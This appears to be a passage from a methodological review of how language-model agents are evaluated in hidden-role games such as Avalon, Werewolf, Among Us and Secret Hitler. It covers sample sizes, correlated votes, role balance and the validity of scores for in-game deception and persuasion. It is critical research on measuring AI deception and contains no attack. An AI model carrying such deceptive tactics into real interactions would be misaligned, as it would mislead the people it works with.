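| Without planning | 8 | 10 |
| Without the action module | 10 | 8 |
| Without strategy learning | 5 | 6 |

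They concluded that the action module matters to the evil side, which won eight of ten games without it and all ten with it. But even if the module made no difference, both losses in those 20 games would fall in the same set of ten 47 per cent of the time. None of the eight individual comparisons with the complete design is significant at the 5 per cent level. The evidence for the analysis and strategy learning modules is stronger when both sides are combined, since the complete design won 19 of 20 games, compared with 12 without analysis and 11 without strategy learning. The complete design's results also varied on the evil side, where it won 10, 8 and 9 games out of ten in three sets with slightly different settings.

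Rates of rare behaviour are even less certain. Morgana assumed another identity in 10 per cent of games and the Assassin in 15 per cent. These rates probably cover all 20 games of the main experiment, since ten games can't produce a rate of 15 per cent. Morgana would then have done it in two games and the Assassin in three, with intervals of 3 to 30 per cent and 5 to 36 per cent. In half of those 20 games, the evil players were baseline agents.

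Small samples remain common. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) estimates that one model gained 30.6 percentage points more than another from a change in the software around it. With nine scenarios in each of two games, the interval around that estimate ran from −5.6 to 69.4 points. Cost is a weaker reason for small samples than it was in 2023. In a tournament of 4,588 games, He and colleagues spent about $170 on fees for commercial models, although they ran seven of their ten models on local hardware.

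### Counting games instead of votes

Twenty games with 30 votes each give 600 votes, but these are not 600 separate pieces of evidence. All six votes on a team respond to the same discussion, and a convincing accusation early in a game can affect every later vote. Votes from the same game therefore tend to resemble one another more than votes from different games. The within-game correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. With *m* votes per game, it multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect:

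design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, and the 600 votes hold as much information as 88 independent ones. For an approval rate of 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points instead of 4. Longer games hardly help, because at this correlation a game never provides more information than five independent votes, however many votes it contains.

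The correlation within a group varies from one study to another, so researchers have to estimate it from their own data. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then measured how much each copy's answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed. The correlation ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the top of that range, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. Answers changed more among copies that had talked than among copies that hadn't, but they also changed among copies that spent the same number of turns writing alone, so conversation may account for only part of the change. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting group as one observation, which is safe whatever the correlation is.

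Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error that doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. Applied to votes scored 0 or 1, it is

standard error = (1/*n*) × √[Σ (game total)²]

Here *n* is the number of votes, and a game total is the sum of the votes in one game after subtracting the overall average from each. If the votes in a game all lean the same way, their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. The formula needs a fair number of games to be reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

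Resampling whole games works for scores that have no simple formula. From 20 games, the program draws 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some games appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the score, and repeats this, say, 5,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses this method and resamples the top and bottom of a ratio together. For leader approval rate, each drawn game would contribute both its approvals and its total votes. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), resampling by pairs of models gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as those from treating every conversation as independent.

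Significance tests that shuffle labels between two conditions should also keep the players of each game together. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that shuffling them separately makes the differences expected by chance look too small. Such tests also need a minimum number of games. With three games per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues point out. With four, the minimum would be about 0.03.

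### Games that share a memory

When agents remember earlier games, even whole games are not independent trials. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) therefore counts single games when agents have no memory and whole runs of games when they do. Lan and colleagues ran ten consecutive games on each side, with strategies rewritten after every game, so by this rule each set of ten is one observation. A lucky strategy in the first game could have shaped the other nine. So the Wilson intervals above may be much too narrow, and a single run isn't enough to estimate by how much.

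*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) has only one run, so it calculates its interval by resampling the agents. That interval reflects variation between agents but not between runs. Researchers who want to study learning should start several series with empty memories and compare them at the same stage. For agents that learn over ten games, ten series of ten games are better evidence than one series of 100. Researchers who aren't studying learning can switch it off and count each game separately.

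### Roles, opponents and prompts

The set-up determines which comparisons the results can support.

| Option | What it allows a researcher to compare | Alternative | What the alternative allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced roles | Models across the whole game and on each side | One fixed role | Models in that role, with more data on it |
| Copies of one model | The same model with and without a change | Mixed tables | Different models playing one another |
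| Fixed opponents | Many models on equal terms, against those opponents only | Round robin, where every model meets every other | Models against a range of opponents |
| Rotated names and seats | Models, without the effects of position | Fixed names, rotated seats | Reputations that build up over several games |
| Capped message length | What models say in the same space | No cap | How models talk when left alone |
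| Neutral prompt | What models choose to do | Strategic prompt | How well models carry out a given strategy |

A model can play one side of a game much better than the other. He et al. rated ten models on a scale where 1000 is average. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of any model on the Resistance side (1296) but a middling one as a Spy (1076). Some games also favour one side by design. In their version of The Chameleon, the lone Chameleon had a 200-point advantage even when every player moved at random. Models should therefore be compared within the same role, and the program should give each model each role a set number of times so that chance doesn't make the counts uneven.

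The choice of opponents can greatly change a model's win rate. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89 per cent of games against other models but 37 per cent against GPT-5-mini villagers. When copies of one model play each other, a high werewolf win rate could come from strong werewolves or weak villagers. These games are still useful for testing a change to one side while the other stays the same.

He and colleagues also checked whether their overall ratings depended on the opponents. They grouped each model's opponents as stronger, similar or weaker, and in 21 of 25 cases the model's win rate was within 2 percentage points of what the ratings predicted. This check pooled 18 games, so opponents could still matter a great deal in Werewolf alone. A random fifth of the tournament gave nearly the same ranking as the whole (correlation 0.94). But the models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters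 to GPT-5-mini, and separating two similar models would take far more games.

Experiments should control for seats as carefully as for roles. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) records results for model A against model B separately from those for B against A, because a player's position can determine its seat, colour or role. Where speaking last is an advantage, as Costa and Vicente found in Mafia, each model should speak last equally often.

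Capping message length, as Lan and colleagues did at 100 words, removes the advantage of writing more, but it may also handicap a model that would have used the extra space to present evidence.

Strategic advice in a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrote strategy guides for itself, and only one side played with a guide. A guide based on ten practice games of Werewolf raised the werewolves' win rate from 37 to 67 per cent, while one written from the rules alone lowered it to 18 per cent. In Resistance, Spies using the guide written from the rules were instructed to fail every mission they were both on, which exposed them, and they won 1 game in 60. Researchers who want to compare models' own strategies should keep such advice out of the prompt. Those who include it should give both models the same text and publish it.

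### Failures that look like strategy

A Witch in Werewolf who never uses her poison may be cautious, or the program may have been unable to read her answers. Gao and colleagues designed their July 2026 audit of Werewolf agents to distinguish these two cases. When an answer is unusable, their program substitutes a safe legal move, known as a fallback. Fallbacks can hurt one side more than the other. A failed Witch action becomes a skipped turn, but if one werewolf fails to name a victim, its partners can still name one. An overloaded model service could therefore weaken the village and make its players look like poor strategists.

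For each decision, the audit logs the agent's role, the phase of the game, the prompt version, the move as the program read it, the number of retries and any fallback. It also logs the response time and whether the prompt exceeded its length limit, because an agent may fail to answer an accusation that was cut from its prompt. In one set of 200 games with 11,724 decisions, there were 28 fallbacks (0.24 per cent of decisions) and no model errors, retries or prompts over the limit.

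Gao and colleagues also ran 100 games with 32 tasks at a time instead of 4. There were still no errors, but the village won 30 per cent of these games, compared with 39 per cent at the lower load. The margin of error on this 9-point difference is about 11 points, so it could be due to chance, but a moderate effect of load is also possible.

He and colleagues separate technical failures from the models' own mistakes. If a request to a model fails, they replay the game. If the model answers in the wrong format, the answer counts as its move, usually as no action. Counting these answers is fair when ranking complete agents. A study of social skill should also report the results without them, since they were most common among the smallest models.

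The audit measures belief accuracy separately from whether actions follow beliefs. Accuracy is how often the rule-based tracker's top suspect is a werewolf, and consistency is how often the agent acts against that suspect.

| Who saw the tracker's suspicions | Top suspect was a werewolf | Agent acted against the top suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Village side only | 49.3% | 37.0% |
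| Werewolves only | 89.9% | 9.2% |

The figures for both sides combined are misleading, because werewolves already know their partners and have little reason to act against them. In the village-only figures, the tracker was only modestly better than chance (about 37.5 per cent), and players followed it at a higher rate than in the combined figures. Telling agents more firmly to follow the tracker raised consistency only from 25 to 28 per cent. The village's win rate fell from 41 to 36 per cent, a change well within the margin of error for 80 games per version.

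Detailed logs can also link a result to particular mistakes. Witches poisoned 22 players on their own side in 200 games without the suspicions, and 4 in 200 games with them. They poisoned 7 werewolves in each set of games.

### A plan for comparing two models' influence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether model A or model B is better at winning votes in six-player Avalon, and considers a difference of 10 percentage points large enough to matter. For a significance test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *d*, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

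number of games = 7.85 × *V* / *d*²

where *V* is the variance of the difference between A's score and B's in a single game. If the researcher compared win rates and each model won about half its games, *V* would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and each model would need about 390 games. Even then, a win depends on much besides influence.

Starting both models from the same deal lowers *V* only if the deals that suit one also suit the other. Gao and colleagues played 200 deals with and without the tracker's suspicions. The village won 58 deals only with the suspicions and 21 only without them. These counts imply that matching the deals reduced the variance by only about 10 per cent, probably because games from the same deal soon diverge. In a study by He and colleagues, which played each deal of Survivor twice, the winner changed in 73 per cent of deals.

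Saved positions give a closer match, because A and B speak at the same moment to the same listeners:

1. A fixed panel of other models plays Avalon without memory between games. The program balances roles, names and seats.
2. The program saves each game once, after a leader has proposed a team. Using one position per game keeps the observations independent.
3. The program picks a speaker other than the leader, a Loyal Servant in half the games and Morgana in the other half. It tells the speaker to argue for the team in half of each group and against it in the rest.
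4. Models A and B each write a message of up to 100 words from the saved position, with the same neutral prompt. A control replay uses a fixed sentence that states the same preference without a reason.
5. The other five players vote after each version. A model's score is the share who vote the way it wanted.

The researcher needs the control to tell whether either model's arguments had any effect, although it cancels out when B's score is subtracted from A's. If a request fails, the program reruns all three versions of that position. The researcher reports unclear votes separately.

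Suppose the listeners split about evenly and their votes at a position have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of one model's score is then (0.25/5) × (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.09. If A's and B's scores have a correlation of 0.3, because some groups are easier to persuade than others, then *V* is 2 × 0.09 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.126. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.126 / 0.01, or about 100 games.

A pilot of 20 games can replace these assumptions with an estimate, but the estimated standard deviation could easily be 15 per cent too low. The study would then need about a third more games, so 130 is a safer number. With 65 games in each role, the study could detect a difference of about 12 points within a role. It could show that A's lead was larger as Morgana than as a Loyal Servant only if the two leads differed by about 17 points.

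Repeating the messages may take less compute than playing more games, because each repeat needs only one message and five votes. If three quarters of *V* comes from variation between runs at the same position, three messages per model would halve *V*, and about 50 games would be enough. The researcher would need to average each model's three scores before comparing models, because the scores don't come from three separate games.

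The researcher can run a null test by collecting an extra message from A at each position and comparing A with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar test. A clear difference between the two sets of A's messages would point to a fault in the procedure, such as a prompt that changes between versions.

With 130 games and one message per model, the margin of error is about 6 points. If A leads by 2 points, the interval runs from about −4 to +8. A 10-point lead is then unlikely, but a 5-point lead is still plausible, so the researcher can't call the models equal unless they decided beforehand that differences of up to 8 points don't matter. Comparing ten models means 45 pairs, about two of which would look significant by chance alone. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this and can estimate how many observations a comparison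 needs.

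## Whether social scores agree with winning and with human play

A researcher can check a social score by testing whether high-scoring players win more games and whether the models play as people do. Neither check is enough to show that the score measures what its name suggests.

A team can win despite a poor persuader, because its other members or its opponents' mistakes may decide the game. A good persuader can also lose games for its own side. Suppose a Villager in seven-player Werewolf can get anyone eliminated but picks targets at random. Two of the other six players are wolves, so the village eliminates one of its own two times in three. Lan and colleagues' baseline agents similarly earned high approval for their Avalon teams but won few games. Human play is also an imperfect standard, because people sometimes play badly and a model can copy a human habit without the skill behind it.

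### Do compliant models win more often?

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that tend to assert themselves with models that tend to accommodate others. Each model first answered a 70-item questionnaire about situations such as negotiating, marketing and public speaking. The scale ran from 0, for always choosing the more compliant answer, to 100, for always choosing the more persuasive one. Kimi K2 scored highest, at 94.6, and GLM 4 lowest, at 86.0.

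The models then played eight-player Werewolf, with two wolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Witch. Each model played 72 games in random roles. The more persuasive models won 40 to 51 per cent of their games, and the more compliant ones won 54 to 57 per cent. He, Huang and colleagues concluded that compliance helps models cooperate on the village side and hide as wolves.

The difference in wins is small. The persuasive models won 29 to 37 games each and the compliant ones 39 to 41, and the margin of error on a single model's win rate is about 12 percentage points. Luck with roles could also matter. A model should be a wolf in 18 of 72 games on average, but 22 would be normal. If villagers won 70 per cent of games and wolves 30 per cent, those four extra games as a wolf would lower its expected wins by 1.6, which is nearly the gap of two wins between the most successful persuasive model and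 the least successful compliant one.

General ability may also explain why the compliant models won more. They identified roles more accurately (44 to 53 per cent, compared with 35 to 42 per cent), which would help them win whatever their social style. The study doesn't control for ability, although its models range from GPT-3.5 (2022) to Gemini 3.5 (2026). Gemini 3.5 was among the most persuasive, so the persuasive models weren't all older ones. But the questionnaire covered only a dozen models, and one or two weak players could account for much of the pattern.

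The questionnaire is a doubtful measure of behaviour in the game. The highest and lowest scores differ by 8.6 points, or about six questions out of 70, and even GLM 4 mostly chose the persuasive answers, so "compliant" here means slightly less persuasive than the other models. The games may also have given the models little chance to show a persuasive style. In one published game, seven models shared just two opening sentences, one of which was "I will first look at speeches and votes rather than locking in a judgment."

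The evidence about wolves comes from six line-ups with fixed roles, each playing 20 games. The study reports how accurately players identified each other, grouped by model developer and by role. Matching the two sets of figures shows which models were the wolves.

| Developers of the two wolf models | Line-up | Games the wolves won |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (both wolves) | R1 | 2 of 20 |
| OpenAI (both wolves) | H1 | 2 of 20 |
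| Google and Alibaba | H2 | 5 of 20 |
| Anthropic and DeepSeek | L1 | 9 of 20 |
| Zhipu and ByteDance | R2 | 9 of 20 |
| Zhipu and ByteDance | L2 | 4 of 20 |

He, Huang and colleagues contrast the persuasive wolves in R1 and H1 with the compliant wolves in R2 and L1. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, both OpenAI models, were the wolves in both R1 and H1, so their poor results may only mean that this pair plays badly. The Zhipu and ByteDance models, which had the two lowest questionnaire scores, won 9 games in one line-up and 4 in the other. Compliance can't explain that drop, because the wolves were the same in both line-ups, though chance or different opponents could.

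A better test would vary persuasiveness within one model. The model could play matched games under two prompts, one telling it to argue for its own view and the other telling it to build on other players' views. The researcher would then check the messages to confirm that the model behaved differently under the two prompts before comparing its wins.

### Influence without role inference

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to win in six games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training was unstable, which suggests that wins are not a good guide to social skill. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but finished at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler went best, with an average of 0.61, perhaps because its elections and policies give clearer evidence of who is on which side.

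Zhang and colleagues blame the reward, because it discourages good arguments that a model makes in games it loses. They had more success when they trained a model to play only the Assassin in Avalon. The Assassin improved steadily while its messages became shorter, and it often did little more than agree with others until it had to guess which player was Merlin. Its rising win rate is therefore good evidence of role inference but doesn't measure persuasion.

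Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts without training. They gave models playing the village side in Werewolf an instruction to infer hidden roles, an instruction to plan how to influence the other players, both, or neither. With neither, Qwen3-4B won 21 per cent of its games. The influence instruction alone lowered this to 12 per cent, the role-inference instruction alone raised it to 30 per cent, and the two together raised it to 34 per cent. They suggest that influence can strengthen a mistaken suspicion unless the model also has a good idea of who the wolves are.

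That explanation is plausible, but the fall from 21 to 12 per cent is weak evidence for it. With 100 games per prompt, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, and with 200 games about 7. The other four models gained between 2 and 9 points with the influence instruction alone, and all five did best with both instructions.

A later experiment allows a more direct comparison of the two skills. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play the whole village side in nine-player Werewolf, this time rewarding role inference and influence instead of wins. They tested it in 100 games against each of nine wolf models, and it won between 72 and 96 per cent of them, depending on the opponent. Across the nine opponents, its win rate correlated at 0.91 with how accurately it identified roles, but only at 0.49 with how often other players voted as it intended. The second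 correlation could easily be chance with so few opponents.

### Ratings from wins in Among Us

Deception is harder to check against wins, because a player in a deceptive role can win without deceiving anyone. In the text version of Among Us used in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), impostors can win by killing enough crewmates or by surviving until time runs out. The benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 8,718 games. The thesis lists 21 models from seven families, although its abstract refers to 21 model families.

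Before and after each meeting, the program privately asks every agent how likely it thinks each of the other players is to be an impostor and how it plans to vote. AmongUs-X calculates eight measures from these answers and the game log.

| Measure | What it captures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | How close a player's suspicions are to the true roles | Beliefs |
| Deceptive efficacy | How far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting | Beliefs |
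| Belief volatility | How much a player's suspicions change during a meeting | Beliefs |
| Social influence | How much the other players' voting intentions change during a meeting | Voting intentions |
| Intra-faction consensus | Whether one side's votes concentrate on the same target | Voting intentions |
| Alibi grounding | Overlap between the rooms a player claims to have visited and those it did visit | Messages and game log |
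| Zero-shot coordination | Whether teammates spread out over the map and make matching claims about where they were | Messages and game log |
| Objective-viability trade-off | Whether a player completes tasks or kills while also staying alive | Game log |

Mirakhor then gave 20 of the models separate ratings as crewmates and as impostors, based on their win rates against other models. The crewmate rating correlated at 0.81 with detection. The impostor rating correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy and 0.47 with the objective-viability trade-off. Mirakhor concludes that win-based ratings reflect detection but not deception.

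The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the two headline figures suggest. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate link between deception and winning remains possible. The gap is also much narrower under two other rating systems. Bradley–Terry ratings had correlations of 0.44 with detection and 0.19 with deception, and TrueSkill ratings had correlations of 0.48 and 0.17. The link between impostors' ratings and the objective-viability trade-off is partly built in, because the trade-off counts kills, which help impostors win.

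Deceptive efficacy doesn't separate the effect of an impostor's lies from the effect of the evidence crewmates share in meetings. When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had a negative score, meaning crewmates suspected the impostor more after a meeting than before it. Mirakhor takes this to mean that impostors win without deceiving anyone, but shared evidence would raise suspicion even if the lies were working. An impostor with a score of −0.05 may have kept suspicion from rising by 0.20. A control replay in which the impostor makes only a neutral statement would show how much its words helped.

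The social influence score is even less informative about individuals. It measures how much the other players' average voting intentions changed over the whole meeting, so every speaker gets nearly the same score, whether or not they changed anyone's mind.

Detection scores also need to be compared with chance. A crewmate who knows only the number of impostors and suspects every other player equally scores 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of impostors among the other players. That can be almost as high as the models' scores of 0.76 to 0.86 out of 1 in self-play, where Mirakhor calls detection solved.

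| Crewmates and impostors | Score for suspecting everyone equally | Models' average score | Games the crewmates won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 94% |
| 5 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 5 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 65% |

The chance figures are approximate because they assume that everyone is still alive. Even so, the models detected impostors only modestly better than chance in games with one impostor, and no better than chance in games with two. The number of impostors also had a much larger effect on who won than most differences between models did.

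### Secret Hitler and human experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compares language models with people in the game Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, three liberals play against a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. In each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes. If the vote passes, the two secretly choose a policy from cards the president has drawn. Liberals win by passing five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Fascists win by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three have passed.

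Bauer introduced three metrics:

- **Role Identification Accuracy** is the share of a player's private guesses about others' roles that are right. "Unknown" counts as wrong.
- **Deception Retention Rate** is how well a fascist or Hitler hides its role from an observer. A guess of "liberal" or "unknown" scores 1, mistaking a fascist for Hitler or the reverse scores 0.5, and the correct role scores 0. The rate is the average.
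- **Game State Impact Rate** is the average change in a side's position after a player's actions. A formula rates the position from −1 (fascist advantage) to +1 (liberal advantage), using such things as policies passed and the risk of Hitler's election. The sign is reversed for fascist players, so a positive rate always means that the player helped its side.

A liberal who guesses roles at random, in the right proportions, would score 37.5 per cent for role identification. Only two of the five models Bauer tested did better, and the best, R1 Distill 70B, scored 44.3 per cent. For deception retention, a fascist or Hitler would score 70 per cent if an observer guessed at random in proportion to the five roles, so that score is not evidence of skill.

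The reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, were worse at hiding their roles, partly because their private reasoning sometimes appeared in the public chat. This happened when the reasoning was cut off before the marker that ends it. The score therefore reflects how the program handled the output as well as how well the model lied.

The third metric sometimes doesn't match win rates. As Hitler, Llama 3.3 70B won 84.6 per cent of its games but had an impact of −0.052, so its actions usually hurt its own side's position. Three of the other four models also won often as Hitler but had a negative impact. This makes sense because Hitler can win by acting like a helpful liberal until the others elect it chancellor, and the formula lowers its impact score for the liberal policies that earn their trust. All these wins came against four scripted opponents, so they are weak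 evidence of how the models would do against people.

Bauer compared the language models' games with about 1,000 games by experienced human players on secrethitler.io. The human games lasted 12.9 rounds on average, while the model games lasted 7.6 to 8.4. Bauer attributes much of the difference to the models' readiness to agree. But most of the human games had seven players, while the model games had five players, four of them scripted, so the number of players and the scripts may explain much of the difference.

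The share of votes in favour of proposed governments shows how a single average can mislead.

| | All rounds | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–7 | Round 8 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 53% | 68% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 75% | 48% | 32% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 64% | 72% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95% | 99% | 94% | 83% |

Gemma 3 27B's overall figure was the closest to that of human players, but the model was more trusting than people early in the game and far more suspicious by the end. It also had the lowest overall win rate of the five models. R1 Distill 70B's overall figure was less human, but it was closer to people than Gemma was both early and late in the game, and it won most often.

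Bauer also compared models' decisions with those of expert players in the same situations. The models took over near the end of real games, chose a chancellor and voted. When a model's nominee was on the same side as the expert's, Llama 3.3 70B voted as the expert had 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent for a random player and 86.7 per cent for a rule-based one. The rule-based player follows a published strategy guide and never bluffs. Its votes matched the experts' most often even though it cannot read or persuade other players, so agreement with experts on votes can't by itself be evidence of social skill.

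Comparisons of persuasion tactics are less reliable. Bauer reports that people appealed more to friendship, favours and authority, while models appealed more to consistency. But the model that labelled the messages had an average precision of only 7.6 per cent across the six tactics when checked against human labels, so most of its labels were wrong by that standard. The human labels were also inconsistent.

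### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared how well models and people hide their roles in Mafia. They ran 35 games, each with ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia, and collected 28 human games with similar rules. GPT-4 Turbo then read each transcript, with the roles removed, and guessed which two players were mafia. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

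| Transcript up to | Games between models | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

Over all days, the detector succeeded on 52.3 per cent of transcripts from models and 58.6 per cent of those from people. Random guessing would have succeeded on 37.8 per cent and 40.3 per cent respectively, with the human figure higher because the human games had slightly fewer players on average. Kao and colleagues concluded that models deceive better than people.

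The difference is too small to support such a claim. Subtracting chance shrinks the gap from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The transcripts are also not independent, because the detector processed each game repeatedly as it grew longer. Among the first three days, the gap is widest on day 1, but even that gap could be due to chance, and on day 4 the order reverses.

The transcripts also differ in length, averaging about 29,500 words for a game between models and about 430 for a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that long transcripts did not overwhelm the detector, since its accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could have improved accuracy more than the extra text reduced it.

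A more basic problem is that the detector can't distinguish skilled lying by the mafia from unhelpful talk by the bystanders. It has to find the two players who stand out, but ten copies of GPT-4o may sound alike whatever their roles, which would make the mafia hard to find. A fairer test would put a person or a model in the same seat, among the same players, with the same limit on message length.

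*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton thesis, suggests the opposite. It had people play Avalon live with different numbers of AI agents on the Evil team. Teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human teams, especially when one person and one agent played together. Poor coordination may have contributed to these losses, so they don't measure only how well the agents lied. But the opponents could question the mixed teams and vote against them, which a detector reading a finished transcript can't do.

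### What resemblance to people establishes

Resemblance to human play matters most to researchers who want models to stand in for people, for example to test a new set of rules before recruiting players. The models need to match how people respond to changes in the game as well as their average behavior. If people become more cautious when the penalty for a wrong vote increases, the models should too, and by a similar amount. A model that responds like people across many such changes is a reasonable stand-in for those situations, whether or not it plays well.

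A model that played like people would not necessarily have human motives, as the rule-based player's votes show. It might still fail to persuade people. The students in Du and Zhang's study trusted the Sheriff more than the other agents but rarely adopted its choice. Findings about people also don't necessarily apply to models. Cui and colleagues chose the traits they rated partly from research on human deception, but warn that this research doesn't validate the traits as measures of deception by language models.

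A model that plays differently from people may be playing worse, or it may have found a better strategy. To tell which, researchers can check whether a score separates strong human players from weak ones. In Bauer's data, players with higher ratings approved 64.8 per cent of governments in the first three rounds, and those with lower ratings approved 72.4 per cent. All five models approved between 71.5 and 99 per cent, close to the weaker players' rate or above it. Early approval is a more useful comparison than overall approval, because the two groups of people differ by only 1.3 percentage points overall. Comparisons of early approval should still use games with the same number of players.

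### Do scores carry over to other games?

Researchers often give scores from different games the same name, such as "deception" or "influence", but the games may reward different things. *MINDGAMES* (2026) ranks models in four games. Ranks in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, are fairly clear evidence of strategy. Ranks in Codenames, a game of word clues, also depend on avoiding errors. In Secret Mafia, a model can rank high by outlasting opponents that make errors as much as by using good strategy. A model that ranks high in both Codenames and Secret Mafia may simply make few errors.

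Scores don't even carry over reliably between roles in the same game. In Bauer's study, R1 Distill 70B won 97 per cent of its games as Hitler and 59 per cent as the ordinary fascist. Both roles involve deception, but Hitler can do well by being agreeable, while the fascist has to manipulate others more actively.

In AmongUs-X, models that were better at detecting impostors were worse at the objective-viability trade-off when they played as impostors, with a correlation of −0.62. Mirakhor sees this as a trade-off between the two roles. However, each game was played between copies of the same model, so when a model was good at detection, its impostors faced crewmates that were good at detection too. Testing whether better detectors are worse impostors would require every model to play impostor against the same crewmates.

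A direct test of whether influence carries over would measure the same models in two games, say Avalon and Werewolf, and correlate their scores. Noise in either score makes this correlation too low. If the researcher knows each score's reliability, meaning its correlation with a second measurement of the same models in the same game, a standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability in game 1 × reliability in game 2)

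Correcting an observed correlation of 0.35 for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 gives 0.59. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with anything from −0.36 to 0.80, and the correction doesn't remove that uncertainty. With 30 models, the range would still be about 0 to 0.63.

The same models should also take a test with no social element, such as logic puzzles in the same answer format. If influence in Avalon predicts puzzle scores as well as it predicts influence in Werewolf, the link between the two games may reflect only general ability. If it still predicts influence in Werewolf among models with similar puzzle scores, that would be better evidence of a social skill that carries over between games.
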